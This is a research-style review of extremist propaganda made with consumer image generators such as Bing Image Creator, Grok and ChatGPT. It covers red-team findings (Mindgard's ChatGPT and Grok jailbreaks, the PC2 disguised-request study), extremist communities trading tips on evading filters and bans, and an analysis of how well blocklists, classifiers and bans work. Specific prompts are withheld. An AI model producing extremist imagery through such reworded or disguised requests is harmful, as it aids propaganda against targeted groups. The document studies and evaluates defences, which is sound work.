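The law is one reason researchers keep such pictures private. In Britain, the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to distribute a terrorist publication if the distributor intends to encourage terrorism or is reckless about doing so. Germany's restrictions on Nazi symbols have exceptions for research and teaching, and the European Union's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online also exempts material published for research. Because these rules mainly concern distribution, making a test picture is generally less risky than publishing a collection of them. But the exceptions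 depend on purpose and context, and researchers working across several countries face more than one set of rules.

To prevent misuse, Giakoumoglou and colleagues offer their data only to vetted researchers, and Zhu and colleagues plan to do the same with their sensitive prompts and pictures. White Circle is withholding its prompts, unsafe pictures and criteria for hate, though it promises to release its criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury. Readers therefore can't tell whether a swastika in a history lesson would have counted towards the 31 per cent for GPT-Image-2.

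## Have extremists made propaganda with consumer image tools?

Extremists have used consumer image generators for propaganda since at least October 2023, when 4chan users began making antisemitic pictures with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator. Researchers have since collected AI-made pictures from white supremacists, Islamic State supporters and several other movements. These collections show that extremists, not only testers, get pictures they can use. They are weaker evidence of how often safeguards fail, because outsiders seldom see refused requests and can rarely tell which tool made a picture.

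### 4chan and Bing Image Creator

Microsoft launched Image Creator in March 2023. In late September it began moving the tool to DALL·E 3, then OpenAI's newest image generator, and on 3 October it opened the new version to everyone for free. Within two days the technology news site 404 Media had published *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images*, the first account of a coordinated campaign on 4chan to make racist pictures with the tool and spread them on larger social networks.

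*The Folly of DALL-E*, by the investigative group Bellingcat, documents examples including photorealistic caricatures of Orthodox Jews preparing to eat a baby, bringing migrants across the US border and carrying out the 9/11 attacks. The first is close to the blood libel, which three of four video generators still reproduced in ADL tests two years later. Another user made a convincing poster for an imaginary Pixar film about the Holocaust, with a smiling cartoon Hitler in front of starving prisoners.

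Much of this activity took place in recurring threads on 4chan's politics board, /pol/, where users made propaganda together as a hobby. One guide compared good and bad AI memes and advised people to make them funny, provocative and easy to understand. It spread to another message board, 8kun, and a white supremacist author promoted it on his website. Other documents covered cases where the tools refused requests. The Sun Journal, a US newspaper, described board members teaching and encouraging one another, so newcomers could learn from others' experience instead of working out the safeguards alone.

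Bellingcat also tested Image Creator, which filtered both prompts and output. The prompt filter seemed to use a list of words that covered the most notorious names of the Nazi period but often missed less familiar references to the same history. Simple requests produced pictures of the Islamic State. One request that named no terrorist group produced a picture of a recognisable Islamic State execution with a children's cartoon character in it.

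Three rival generators, Midjourney, Leonardo AI and Stable Diffusion, also accepted a Nazi-themed request that Bellingcat tried on all of them. But Image Creator generally put more explicit Nazi symbols into its pictures, while Midjourney seemed particularly good at keeping them out. The rivals also handled complicated scenes poorly, offensive or not. Image Creator therefore appealed to propagandists partly because it was a better image generator, not only because its filters had gaps.

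Microsoft told Bellingcat that it was adding guardrails and filters. It told Vice that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time. OpenAI said that Microsoft ran its own safeguards for DALL·E 3. In the quoted statements, neither company named a specific change to the tool or gave a number of blocked requests or banned accounts, so it is difficult to say what Microsoft changed in those first days.

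Other users were making pictures of cartoon characters carrying out the 9/11 attacks. *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters* (2023), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classed this as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported direct harm. It also noted that Microsoft was working on countermeasures. Many of those users were probably joking, though people on /pol/ could also say they were joking.

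The campaign was still going five weeks later, on 10 November, when *4chan users are generating images with Nazi imagery and other “propaganda”* (Kaplan, 2023), an article for the advocacy group Media Matters for America, described threads full of Nazi imagery. Some users had moved on to the war in Gaza and boasted of making fake pro-Israel propaganda, apparently to inflame both sides. That month Microsoft announced a partnership with Tech Against Terrorism to deal with violent extremist content made with AI.

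Bellingcat counted 254 posts on /pol/ that mentioned Image Creator's web address in the first days of October. Kaplan found more than 300 that linked to the tool between late September and 10 November, in threads with at least 100,000 replies. Bellingcat and Kaplan may have searched differently, so the counts don't establish that most of the links date from the first week. Fewer links after that week wouldn't necessarily mean less use, since a regular user needs the link only once. The 100,000 replies include arguments, jokes and requests for help as well as pictures. Many contained an apparent AI image, but Kaplan doesn't say how many.

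### Shared advice and complaints

Users' posts about their attempts are one of the few sources of evidence of refusals. Molas and Lopes (2024), in *Say it's only fictional*, studied such posts for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in the Netherlands. They monitored dozens of far-right groups and threads on 4chan, Telegram, X and Reddit and collected over 100 posts from late 2023 to summer 2024, along with 7,082 replies, 5,552 photos and 816 videos. They kept the 337 items that mentioned AI, seemed to be AI-made or gave advice on making such content.

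Those 337 items include messages and comments as well as pictures, and they also cover chatbots, songs and video. The number is therefore not a count of propaganda images or of successful circumventions. The study is better treated as a detailed account of how one loose community worked.

People in these groups asked which generator had made a picture they admired, tested ideas for one another and voted on results. Banned users were especially useful because they could tell the others what had triggered the ban and how long it lasted, and some recommended less restricted tools. A few people asked others to make pictures for them, perhaps to avoid risking their own accounts. Molas and Lopes describe people making something with a less restricted tool and then returning to a mainstream platform to post it.

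Some offered money, from 2 US dollars a post to 25 dollars for five minutes' work. Molas and Lopes calculate that a person could earn 2,400 dollars in an eight-hour day. That would take 96 customers at the highest price they saw, and they give no evidence that anyone had so many.

Many users in the same groups were frustrated with the tools. Swastikas were a common request but hard to generate, and one user complained that every established public generator was useless for them. Others found that older methods had stopped working. A 4chan user noticed that only 23 people were still posting in a thread and blamed Bing for banning almost everyone else. That was one user's guess, but users steadily exchanged tips on avoiding bans, which suggests that bans were a real nuisance.

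In another post, an anonymous user promised a way around Bing's refusals in 5 to 10 tries. This is not a measurement, because there is no record of what the user wanted or how often the method failed. If the claim were true and the tries were independent, each try would need about a 13 per cent chance of success to give an even chance of succeeding within five tries, or about 7 per cent within ten. If the user meant that success was nearly certain, say 95 per cent, those figures would rise to about 45 and 26 per cent.

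Molas and Lopes take the post as a sign that safeguards were working, since users had to spend more time and more requests on each picture. Their reading is reasonable, but five or ten tries may take only a few minutes, and a person who wants one poster for a large channel may not mind. The risk of a ban was probably a bigger deterrent, because every extra attempt gave the company another violation to notice.

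It is also hard to tell from a complaint whether a safeguard caused the problem. Molas and Lopes discuss a user who could get only 32 seconds of music from a song generator, with the wrong words. They think the tool probably detected that the lyrics were extremist and changed them, but the tool may just have been bad at long songs. Image generators of the time were also bad at lettering and symbols, so some of the failed swastikas may have been drawing errors rather than the result of a safeguard softening the image.

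The researchers withheld the specific prompts that users shared, to avoid spreading them further, but quoted some conversations where they judged the benefit greater than the risk. Without the prompts, other researchers can't rerun the requests to see how often they worked or whether they still do.

Molas and Lopes argue that experts should do less testing in controlled settings and more manual monitoring of extremist groups, because tests miss much of what happens in practice. Monitoring revealed things the audits could not have found, such as the trade in pictures and the use of banned members' experience. But only a test records how many requests someone made, which is needed to calculate how often safeguards fail.

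### Counts from 4chan and Telegram

The 4chan threads from the Bing episode were still running in 2024. For *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025) collected 900 images from April to July of that year and identified 66 unique AI-made ones. They described each by hand and sorted it into categories that could overlap.

| Content | Share of the 66 images | Number of images |
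|---|---|---|
| Recognisable figures | 69.7% | 46 |
| Racist elements | 28.8% | 19 |
| Antisemitic content | 28.8% | 19 |
| Pepe the Frog, a cartoon meme | 19.7% | 13 |
| Nazi-related imagery | 9.1% | 6 |

The 9.1 per cent with Nazi imagery therefore amounts to six pictures. The 66 weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the underlying share could be anywhere from about 4 to 18 per cent. Over 800 of the 900 images came from an X account that reposts material from 4chan, and only a little over 100 came directly from the 4chan threads. The percentages therefore partly reflect what the person running that account chose to repost.

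Gaba and De Cristofaro used an automatic detector to decide which images were AI-made, accepting those that scored above 0.85. They give no error rate for the detector on this kind of image. A first detection method had wrongly flagged screenshots and other ordinary images. They did not identify which tool made each image, although they write that users in the threads discussed DALL·E most.

Gaba and De Cristofaro conclude that users can readily get around the filters on commercial tools or turn to less restricted ones. This may well be true, and the Bing episode supports it, but it doesn't follow from 66 finished pictures. They did not record the requests behind the pictures or any refusals, and a user might not have had to get around a filter to make a picture of a politician with a rifle.

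In January 2025 GNET published a larger count, from 38 public white supremacist Telegram channels, in *AI or Aryan Ideals?* (Dean, 2025). Dean searched posts from January 2018 to April 2024 for terms related to AI, then manually checked posts that contained only pictures, video or sound. He found 1,077 instances of engagement with AI in 850 posts.

White supremacists used AI, rather than only discussing it, in 447 of those instances. Image propaganda accounted for 222, or about half. The most common type was the hateful meme, typically an AI version of an older antisemitic or racist cartoon. Next came pictures glorifying the movement's heroes, mostly SS soldiers and mythical Aryan warriors. Audio and video propaganda, such as translated Hitler speeches and songs in a cloned voice, appeared 44 times. Fakes meant to deceive appeared only 34 times, so these users seem to have cared more about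 style and humour than about passing pictures off as photographs.

The 222 instances come to fewer than six per channel. Dean included only channels that already contained posts about AI, so the study can't show how common the practice was among white supremacists in general. It runs only up to spring 2024, before the recent improvements in image generators' lettering and editing, so current numbers could be much higher.

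Some of the propaganda used only permitted images. Dean describes users who asked an image generator for a scene from European history, received people of several ethnicities, and posted the result as proof that the technology is biased against white people. In one example, Bing produced a black family when asked for a traditional Viking family. No extremism filter would have stopped that picture, because the only extremist content was the comment someone added on Telegram.

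Extremists also make images about current events. GNET described English-speaking extreme-right accounts on X that posted AI images anticipating victory in the 2024 French elections. After the defeat they posted others, including one of a white woman lamenting the result. Speed probably matters more for such propaganda than getting an exact picture, since an election meme loses much of its value within days.

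### Islamic State supporters

Supporters of the Islamic State took up the same tools at about the same time. For *AI Caliphate* (2024), Criezis collected 286 images that pro-Islamic State accounts had made with AI, improved with AI or shared. The accounts were on Instagram, Pinterest, the art site Pixiv and a platform listed as "Meta". Anime-style cartoons were the most common, followed by imitations of traditional painting. The Islamic State flag appeared in 45 per cent of the posts. Weapons appeared in 121 images, about three-quarters of which also had the flag.

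One person made 215 of the 286 images, or 75 per cent. The collection therefore shows how much one dedicated supporter can produce, but it is a poor sample of what Islamic State supporters make in general. The creator confirmed in public comments that they used AI as part of their process and said they wanted to make a wide variety of original work. Another 28 images came from an account whose AI images did not explicitly support the Islamic State. Of the nine images from another account, only one explicitly supported the group.

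It is unclear how the flags got into the pictures. Criezis writes that AI does not reproduce the flag, but also that some programs copied it exactly when given certain words and others came close enough for the flag to be corrected by hand. The main creator combined AI with hand drawing and photo editing, so a finished picture of a fighter under the flag doesn't prove that an image generator drew the flag. The tool may have produced only an anonymous armed man, which many companies' rules allow, and the supporter may have added the rest.

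Criezis reports that creators tried different wordings until they got what they wanted, as the far-right users also described doing, but gives no count of attempts and doesn't name the programs. Criezis also warns that filters for the group's name are easy to work around.

About 22 per cent of the images had a blurred or partly covered flag. The main creator posted clear versions on Pinterest and Pixiv, so the flags were obscured to avoid removal from Instagram and the "Meta" accounts, not to get past an image generator.

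Criezis coded 44 per cent of the pictures in this collection as executions and 33 per cent as terrorist attacks. By contrast, VOX-Pol reported in October 2026 that AI-made jihadist material mostly avoids gore and human faces. One prolific creator's preferences could explain much of the difference. Religious objections may also have mattered. Some followers complained that the creator's pictures of people were un-Islamic, and most of the creator's recent pictures showed only the flag.

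More recent Islamic State material includes pictures that would pass almost any extremism filter. 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* describes a fake photograph of Donald Trump and Bill Clinton in bed that appears often on the group's accounts across several platforms. Supporters use it to talk about Western degeneracy, but its maker may have had no connection with the Islamic State. Supporters also imitate the group's execution videos in Minecraft and Roblox, without an image generator.

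### Grok and requests that needed no workaround

For most of these collections, researchers had to guess each picture's origin from the picture itself. xAI built Grok into X, where anyone could ask for a picture in a public reply and Grok's own account would post the result. Those pictures certainly came from Grok, and the request is often visible as well.

For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) of AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, collected 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026 at the request of about 8,500 users, along with 50,000 posts mentioning Grok. An automated classification labelled at least a quarter of these posts, or about 12,500, as requests for images. Many were questions or other kinds of post, although a summary by AI Forensics calls all 50,000 "requests".

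The pictures included Nazi flags, SS insignia, Adolf Hitler, Islamic State flags and executions. Bouchaud doesn't say how many there were, probably because the study was mainly about sexualised images. A language model labelled every picture for whether it showed a person, their apparent age and gender, how much they were wearing, and whether they were a public figure. Those labels don't identify extremist symbols such as swastikas, so they can't be used to calculate the rate of extremist material among the 20,000 images. The frequently repeated figure of 53 per cent refers to people in minimal clothing.

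The requests behind the extremist pictures were explicit. One asked Grok to swap one extremist flag for another, and Bouchaud took such wording as a sign that the prompt filter was inadequate. The safeguard was weak, since a user who gets an Islamic State flag by asking for it has not circumvented anything.

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from later in January, makes the more general point that users did not need to get around the system because plain requests worked. The brief is mainly about sexualised images, so it is not independent evidence on extremism. It also argues that xAI can't call the misuse unforeseeable if users needed no tricks. Whatever its legal merits, that argument would be harder to make against a company whose tool had repeatedly refused the same user.

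Jugendschutz.net's testers had needed a workaround to get an Islamic State flag from Grok, but some of the users whose public requests Bouchaud saw evidently got the flag more easily. Users on X were often editing a picture already posted there, while the testers had asked for a new one on the separate website. xAI may also have changed the safeguards in between.

Not every Nazi picture in such a collection is propaganda. Bouchaud describes a user who had Grok put an SS uniform on a young person who had posted a picture of themselves. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok also accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a picture. Both cases involve a hateful symbol that most companies restrict, but the purpose seems to have been to humiliate someone. They probably should not be counted as recruitment material, even though a count of swastikas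 would include them.

Organised extremists also appear to use Grok. Sibley and Bowes, writing for VOX-Pol, call it a popular tool among British extreme-right individuals and groups, who use it to make pictures and videos promoting their causes.

### The picture in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, AI-made pictures had become common on extremist accounts on mainstream platforms. *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026), an article from the German deradicalisation organisation Violence Prevention Network, describes three Instagram accounts: a far-right account with 24,000 followers, an Islamist account with over 1,600, and a conspiracy-theory account with more than 410,000.

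The far-right account shows proud, blond people, with women raising children and men ready to fight, and portrays migrants as threatening. Its combinations of picture and slogan are also sold as stickers. The Islamist account favors long animated videos of heroic individuals and crowds rising against the German state. This material is very different from the swastikas and caricatures of 2023. A picture of a blond mother with her child breaks no company's rules, and even with its slogan it would usually count as borderline content, so the people who made these images may never have had a request refused.

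The monitoring team presumes that the images are AI-made but does not name a tool. It reports that an activist in the Identitarian movement, a far-right network, is believed to have made the images for the first account.

In two VOX-Pol posts from October, Macdonald and Czerwinsky found AI-made pictures and videos in all four of the groups they studied: jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists, and nihilistic networks that value violence for its own sake. Extreme-right pictures included mixtures of Christian and Nazi symbols, lifelike portraits of ideologues, and Holocaust denial memes. Some that made light of terrorists had received many thousands of reactions on platforms such as TikTok. Crude AI memes were widespread in the nihilistic networks.

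The posts introduce a longer report by VOX-Pol's institute and the Christchurch Call Foundation. VOX-Pol's *Upcoming Webinar* (2026) describes the report as drawing on extensive empirical research. In the second post, VOX-Pol researchers Macdonald and Czerwinsky argue that much AI-made extremist material falls below the thresholds at which platforms and regulators act, because those rules focus on obvious names, slogans and explicit propaganda. For example, some jihadist and far-right users hide symbols in innocent-looking pictures. If they are right, a growing share of extremist use could involve no circumventing of safeguards, and fewer successful jailbreaks would not necessarily mean less propaganda.

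### Known tools and guesses

The studies differ most in how confidently they can connect a picture to a product.

| Source | Material | Evidence that AI made it | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | /pol/ threads, autumn 2023 | Users said so and linked to the tool | Mostly Bing Image Creator, by users' own account |
| Molas and Lopes | 337 items, not all pictures | Users' comments, or appearance | Known only where users named it |
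| Gaba and De Cristofaro | 66 pictures | Automatic detector | Unknown |
| Dean | 222 instances of image propaganda | Terms in the post, or manual review | Bing in one example, otherwise mostly unknown |
| Criezis | 286 pictures | The main creator's own comments, or appearance | Unknown |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 pictures, extremist ones not counted | Grok's account posted them | Grok, for every picture |
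| Violence Prevention Network | Three Instagram accounts | Appearance | Unknown |

A picture is poor evidence about consumer safeguards when the tool that made it is unknown. An image of an SS soldier on Telegram may have come from an open-weight model with no filter, so its maker may have had no safeguards to bypass. Kaplan reports that users in the 2023 threads already hoped to make such memes on their own machines, and the people Molas and Lopes studied discussed training their own tools.

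To tell a weak safeguard from one that a user overcame, a researcher needs to know the tool, the request and any refusals that came before it. Bouchaud could see many of the requests, but not what the same people had tried in private. Bellingcat could see refusals because it made the requests itself. The best evidence that the Bing users overcame safeguards is their own talk of refusals, time-outs and workarounds, together with Bellingcat's finding that similar requests worked.

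The companies may be able to answer some of these questions. Molas and Lopes cite a Microsoft transparency report from December 2023 as evidence that automated detection can trace harmful images made with Bing. Some far-right users also believed this, and altered their files before posting them so that Microsoft would not recognise them as Bing images.

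## Do fixes hold once a weakness is reported?

In the few published follow-ups, companies' fixes blocked the reported request but not small variations on it. These follow-ups covered sexual and violent pictures, not extremist propaganda. The best-measured defence against reworded requests comes from a study of fake pictures of politicians, and there is no sign that any company has adopted it.

### Blocking a request or covering its meaning

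When someone reports a prompt that gets past the safeguards, the company's quickest fix is to add that prompt and close copies of it to a blocklist. This will probably block almost no legitimate requests, but it doesn't stop a different prompt for the same picture.

Blocking a request however it is worded takes more work. The company might retrain its classifier on many versions of the request, or add a rule to the output filter that describes the forbidden picture. Either fix should also stop wordings nobody has reported, but it is more likely to block legitimate requests, such as the teacher's request for a 1930s street.

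An outsider can check whether a company has fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the reported prompt by asking for the same picture in wordings the company has never seen. If the model refuses the old prompt but accepts the new ones, the company has only blocked the prompt. The outsider also needs to try similar but harmless requests, because a company can pass the first test by refusing the whole subject. Sora 2 refused several prompts that the ADL had shared with OpenAI, which is consistent with either kind of fix.

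OpenAI has taken the broader approach to at least one subject, biological safety. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, it wrote a version of its biological safety policy specifically for images, applied it to everything that enters or leaves the image generator, and tested the automated monitor on 772 pictures related to that subject. The system card describes no equivalent work on extremism.

### Mindgard's two reports on ChatGPT

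Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, twice found ways to get forbidden pictures from ChatGPT in the first half of 2026. The company has a commercial interest in such findings, but its two cases are the clearest public record of what happened after a weakness was reported.

The first case involved sexualised pictures of real and invented people. Mindgard found the weakness on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published a notice on 19 February, according to its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) reports that Mindgard then changed its prompt slightly and still got troubling pictures.

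The June case received more attention because the BBC covered it. B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026) summarises the BBC's report that Mindgard had used a harmless-looking prompt to obtain graphically violent and sexualised pictures of AI-generated adults. After the BBC asked about the findings, OpenAI said it had added safeguards "against this type of prompt". Mindgard said that further small changes could still produce such pictures.

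OpenAI's wording suggests that it tried to block more than one exact request, but Mindgard's reply shows that the fix was incomplete. Either the fix was narrower than it sounded, or this type of prompt is hard to define. The news accounts don't give the number of variations Mindgard tried, and one success in two attempts would indicate a much weaker fix than one in 200. The BBC withheld the prompt, which makes copying harder but also prevents other researchers from checking the fix.

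OpenAI was slow to respond, at least in public. Malwarebytes reports that Mindgard told OpenAI about the weakness in May and had apparently received no answer by 22 June, when Mindgard published its own account, three days after the BBC's story. OpenAI may have been working on the problem in the meantime.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported that about 99 per cent of hostile attempts on ChatGPT Images 2.0 ended safely. Mindgard's finding doesn't contradict that figure, because OpenAI wrote the test prompts itself and they may not have covered the weakness Mindgard found.

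A fix at one company also does not protect other companies' image generators. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that Mindgard had found the same weakness in Grok. Grok's pictures looked more stylised than ChatGPT's, and its developer did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

### How many refusals show that a fix works?

Axios tried the prompt on Grok and got only refusals, although Mindgard had shared a video of it working the previous weekend. Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts may be accurate. If a prompt works 5 per cent of the time, ten independent attempts will all fail in about 60 per cent of cases.

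A tester needs *n* refusals in a row to be 95 per cent confident that forbidden requests succeed at a rate below *p*, where (1 − *p*)ⁿ is no more than 0.05. Ruling out a rate of 5 per cent or more takes 59 refusals, and ruling out 1 per cent or more takes 299. A journalist can therefore quickly show that a fix has failed, since one forbidden picture is enough, but can hardly show that it works.

Comparing two rounds of tests is also difficult. Malwarebytes cites a test in which Grok made sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts (82 per cent), and a second round five days later in which it did so for 29 of 43 (67 per cent). Even if nothing had changed between the rounds, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

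A fix can also stop working later, when the company changes something else. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the industry body GIFCT (the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism), El Karhili, Gleeson and Gilmour (2025) note that AI systems continually change, which opens them to new problems. A test of a fix is therefore good evidence only for the version tested.

### Disguised requests and a defence in two layers

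In *PC2*, Choi, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested a broader kind of defence. They wrote 240 requests for realistic pictures of 36 public figures in fabricated political scenes. Some of the scenes showed a current leader beside a Nazi or al-Qaeda flag, while others showed the leader displaying a slogan about disputed territory. Such pictures mainly serve to smear someone, so only part of the test comes close to extremist propaganda, and the paper doesn't report results for that part separately.

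In November 2025, ChatGPT refused all 240 direct requests with each of three chat models, but most requests succeeded when the researchers disguised them. A request counted as successful if the picture kept the political meaning and recognisably showed the right person. Five people judged the results after practising on shared examples, and their agreement on a practice set was high (kappa = 0.84). People can agree more easily on whether a picture shows a particular president with a particular flag than on whether it is hateful.

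| Chat model | Objects and gestures (121 requests) | Slogans (119 requests) | All 240 | All 240, with the request check added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.6% | 84.9% | 86.3% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 50.4% | 68.3% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.6% | 79.0% | 76.3% | 18.3% |

All three used the same image model, so the differences probably come from the chat models and from how well the researchers had tuned their method to each. GPT-5.1 was stricter than GPT-5 about flags and gestures but much more permissive about slogans, with 94 successes against 60, a difference far too large to be chance. Someone who retested only the flags would have concluded that the safeguards were improving.

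The last column shows the effect of the defence's first layer, which rewords a disguised request more uniformly so that the existing safeguards can assess it as a whole. This works on any similarly disguised request, including ones the researchers had not tried. Between 34 and 44 requests per model still succeeded because part of the disguise survived the rewording.

The second layer inspects the finished picture. Choi and colleagues started with LlavaGuard, an open-source filter that checks pictures against a written policy. With its standard policy, it caught 33 of 207 forbidden pictures. It passed a picture of a politician giving a Nazi salute, which it described as a person in a suit waving a hand. When the researchers added a description of politically harmful pictures to the policy, without retraining the filter, it caught 99. The new policy made the filter assess the combined meaning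 of the politician and the symbol instead of judging each object separately.

The improved filter still missed 108 pictures, more than half. It often failed to recognise a head of state and sometimes treated a false slogan as a statement of fact.

Together, the two layers cut the success rate against GPT-4o from 86.3 to 11.7 per cent. The picture check caught 16 of the 44 pictures from requests that got past the first layer, or 36 per cent, compared with 48 per cent of the full set. With so few pictures, the difference could be chance, but OpenAI's own layers also tend to miss some of the same cases as each other.

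With 11.7 per cent of attempts still succeeding, a persistent user who tried a new request each time and would accept any of these pictures would have about a 71 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. As with the self-check for step-by-step attacks, the researchers tested the defence only against the method it was designed to stop, so an attacker who knew about the defence might find a way around it.

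Choi and colleagues reported the weakness to OpenAI and Google before publication. The method still worked when they repeated it about two weeks after the main tests, but they didn't test it after any fix. OpenAI has since replaced the image model.

### What the defence blocks by mistake

The study's only figure on overblocking is that the improved picture check wrongly flagged one of 207 harmless pictures, or 0.48 per cent. With a sample that size, the true rate could be from about 0.1 to 2.7 per cent. Out of a million harmless pictures of politicians, the check might block 4,800, but the number could plausibly be as low as 900 or as high as 27,000.

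Even the upper figure may be too low for people whose harmless requests come close to the forbidden subject, because the harmless pictures in the test showed politicians in ordinary situations, such as standing in front of the public. A fairer test would include a newspaper cartoon of a president wrapped in an extremist flag, or a history book's illustration of a dictator saluting. Choi and colleagues also give no rate of wrongful refusals for the request check, which did most of the blocking. Those refusals might mostly affect the same people, as the chat model's refusals did in OpenAI's 2025 tests.

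A blanket ban on pictures of politicians would catch more harmful requests, however they were worded, but it would also block political cartoons. In the study, Midjourney did not support pictures of 17 of the 36 public figures and Google's Nano Banana did not support 14, while Google's Nano Banana Pro supported all 36. Nano Banana Pro made pictures for 76.7 per cent of the direct requests, all of which OpenAI's tools had refused, and disguising the requests raised the rate only to 85.4 per cent. It is unclear whether Google had lifted a restriction or Nano Banana could not draw some of those people.

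Better detection can sometimes reduce overblocking without letting more prohibited images through. In November 2026, OpenAI released a new classifier for child sexual abuse material. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that in early tests with partner companies it flagged 48 per cent fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones. If an older system flagged 1,000 images, 300 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520, including the same 300, and false alarms would fall from 700 to 220. The gain may be smaller for extremist images, because whether one is forbidden depends more on context.

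### What bans add

Filters check one request at a time, and a user whose request is blocked can try again. The threat of a ban makes each blocked request risky. Users' complaints about bans after the 2023 campaign with Microsoft's tool suggest that bans were at least a nuisance.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each refusal leads to a ban with probability *b*. The user may succeed at once. If not, the account survives with probability 1 − *b*, and the user is back at the starting point. The chance of eventual success, *S*, is therefore

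*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*S*

which simplifies to

*S* = *p* / (*p* + *b* − *pb*)

A user who can keep trying without being banned will almost certainly succeed eventually, even if each attempt has only a 5 per cent chance of working. If each refusal carries a 10 per cent risk of a ban, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 34 per cent (0.05 / 0.145).

The company can close an account, but the person may open another. If *S* is the chance of success with one account, the chance of at least one success with *k* accounts is 1 − (1 − *S*)ᵏ. The table assumes that every attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success.

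| Chance that a refusal brings a ban | One account | Three accounts | Five accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 51% | 88% | 97% |
| 10% | 34% | 72% | 88% |
| 20% | 21% | 50% | 69% |
| 50% | 10% | 26% | 39% |

If a banned user can open a new account with probability *r*, the formula still works with *b*(1 − *r*) in place of *b*. Being able to replace a lost account half the time is equivalent to halving the risk of a ban, so the chance of success rises from 34 to 51 per cent. With unlimited accounts, success becomes nearly certain again, and bans only force the user to open more accounts. At a 10 per cent risk, one forbidden picture would take about three accounts on average. Making new accounts harder to open may therefore help as much as banning more people.

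These figures assume that *p* stays the same. It will rise if the user learns from refusals, and it may be zero for some pictures. Bans triggered by refusals also do little when refusals are rare. If a tool accepts 80 per cent of requests for borderline content, a user facing the same 10 per cent risk of a ban after each refusal would get an average of 40 pictures before being banned.

Bans can also affect legitimate users. In one of OpenAI's 2025 tests, the system wrongly refused 20.5 per cent of acceptable requests that were close to forbidden ones. If each refusal carried a 10 per cent risk of a ban, a historian making 20 such requests would have a 34 per cent chance of losing the account. The system wrongly refused only 0.7 per cent of everyday requests, so the chance for 20 of those would be about 1.4 per cent.

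One way to limit this damage is to start with a shorter penalty. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes its newest measures against people who seek sexual material involving children, which aim to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. Technopolis News reports that ChatGPT shows a warning and suspends the account for 24 hours, and that repeat offenders risk permanent removal. Even temporary suspensions would slow a persistent user considerably. If 5 per cent of attempts succeed, a user would fail 19 times on average before succeeding, and a one-day suspension for each failure would add up to 19 days. OpenAI announced these penalties only for child abuse material.

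### What regulators can require

Some companies' safety frameworks let them relax safeguards to match their competitors, according to a Centre for the Governance of AI study cited by Malwarebytes. Legal duties could make relaxing safeguards harder, but existing ones mostly concern published material or general risks, and none clearly requires a company to fix a particular weakness in an image generator.

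The European Union's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online requires hosting services to remove such content within an hour of an order from a national authority. It applies to material available to the public, so it can force a social network to take down a recruitment poster, but it doesn't seem to cover the same poster in a private chat with an image generator.

The EU's Digital Services Act may go further. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's systemic risks (Law Society of Ireland, *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, 2026) and remove illegal content or risk fines (Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) puts the deadline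 in January 2027, so there is no record yet of how OpenAI complies.

The Act also requires services of this size to pay for yearly independent audits, and it lets approved researchers request data. Both could help show whether fixes last. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service. These presumably include how far rules for a search engine cover images the service generates. The duty to remove illegal content also won't cover most borderline material, because it is legal.

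Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can legally require companies to answer questions about how they handle harmful material. In 2024 it sent notices about terrorist and violent extremist content to six companies. Google replied that it had received 258 user reports of suspected AI-made terrorist or extremist material from Gemini between April 2023 and February 2024. These reports were unconfirmed and weren't limited to images, so they don't show how often the safeguards failed, but Google's model cards don't contain even this much information. Asking the same questions every year would at least show whether complaints rise or fall after a change.

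Britain relies more on cooperation. B2B News reports that after the Mindgard story, the country's technology department said the AI Security Institute would keep helping companies improve the tests they run before big launches. Testing before release can't catch a weakness that appears only with a later update, unless the testers test again after that update.

### VOX-Pol's recommendations

VOX-Pol's October 2026 recommendations, which deal directly with extremist material, accompany its longer report, *Artificial Intelligence, Violent Extremism and Nihilistic Violence*. According to VOX-Pol (2026), the report argues that broad, uniform safety tests miss how different movements use particular tools, and calls for separate tests designed with subject experts.

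In their post on the recommendations, Czerwinsky and Macdonald of VOX-Pol ask developers to test for the language, symbols and visual style of each type of extremist, and to publish the results in system cards and transparency reports. This would help because an improvement on one kind of picture can hide a decline on another, as the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 results illustrate. A single percentage for "extremism" can't show whether a fix for neo-Nazi posters did anything about jihadist ones. Separate tests also need enough prompts, since dividing 39 among four movements would give each about ten, too few to detect anything but a very large change.

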